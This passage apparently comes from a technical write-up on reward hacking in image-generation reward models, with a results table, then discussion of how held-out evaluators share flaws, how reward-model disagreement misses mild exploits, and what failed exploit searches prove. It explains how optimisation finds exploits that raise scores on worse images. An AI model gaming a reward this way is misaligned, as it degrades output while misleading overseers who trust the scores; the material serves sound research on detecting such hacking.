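| Average logit after finite-difference training on z | 9.0 | 8.9 | 8.5 | 4.9 |
| Average logit of the best of 100 images | 5.9 | 5.8 | 5.9 | 5.0 |
| Hacked images from another reward model that score above 0.99 | 30% | 28% | 1% | 0% |
| Raters who prefer the highest-scoring images to the original generator's | 20% | 24% | 72% | 63% |

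The scores alone don't distinguish the first column from the third. In both, switching to the logit restarts training and roughly doubles the average logit. Only the raters' judgments show that the higher scores came from worse pictures in one case and better pictures in the other.

When backpropagation through the sampling chain fails, retraining on the logit fixes the saturated head but doesn't help the optimiser, because the gradient still has to pass through the chain. The finite-difference run finds the exploits because it doesn't backpropagate through the chain.

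If 30% of the transferred hacked images score above 0.99, the reward model has exploits, regardless of the results of the training runs or any other test.

The last column is the hardest to interpret because the logit's gradient has fallen to a tenth of its starting size, which is consistent with either a robust feature network or a masked one. The team should plant an exploit and repeat the searches. If the searches miss it, the readings in this column mean very little. If they find it, the team should next try the attack that holds p above 0.99 while lowering another model's score. If that also fails, the team has reasonable evidence that exploits are hard to find with these methods and this generator.

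### Biased judges and untried attacks

A held-out evaluator can share the flaw it is supposed to detect. McAllister and colleagues found that HPSv2 and CLIP scores followed much the same trend as PickScore during training. All three may have tracked real quality, but HPSv2 and PickScore are versions of CLIP, so all three could easily reward the same artefacts. In the FLUX experiment described earlier, three held-out reward models failed to detect a decline that people noticed.

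Disagreement between reward models is only a partial substitute for human ratings. Bukharin and colleagues measured it with two models that differed in their random seeds. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for the original language model's responses, so disagreement was almost useless as a measure of their quality. For responses from their attacker, it was −0.70. Comparing two models can therefore expose an extreme exploit on which they disagree, but miss a mild one or one that both score too highly. Human raters also have biases, and may overlook small defects or prefer an attractive picture that ignores part of the prompt.

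A failed search for exploits is evidence only about that search method. If it finds no exploit on 200 randomly chosen prompts, it would probably succeed on fewer than 1.5% of similar prompts (the 95% upper bound), but a different search could still succeed on all of them. Bukharin and colleagues added their attacker's successes to the reward model's training data, and after two rounds the attacker stopped working. Training against the resulting reward model could run for longer before reward hacking appeared, which is a real improvement, but the reward model had been trained to resist the attack that failed.
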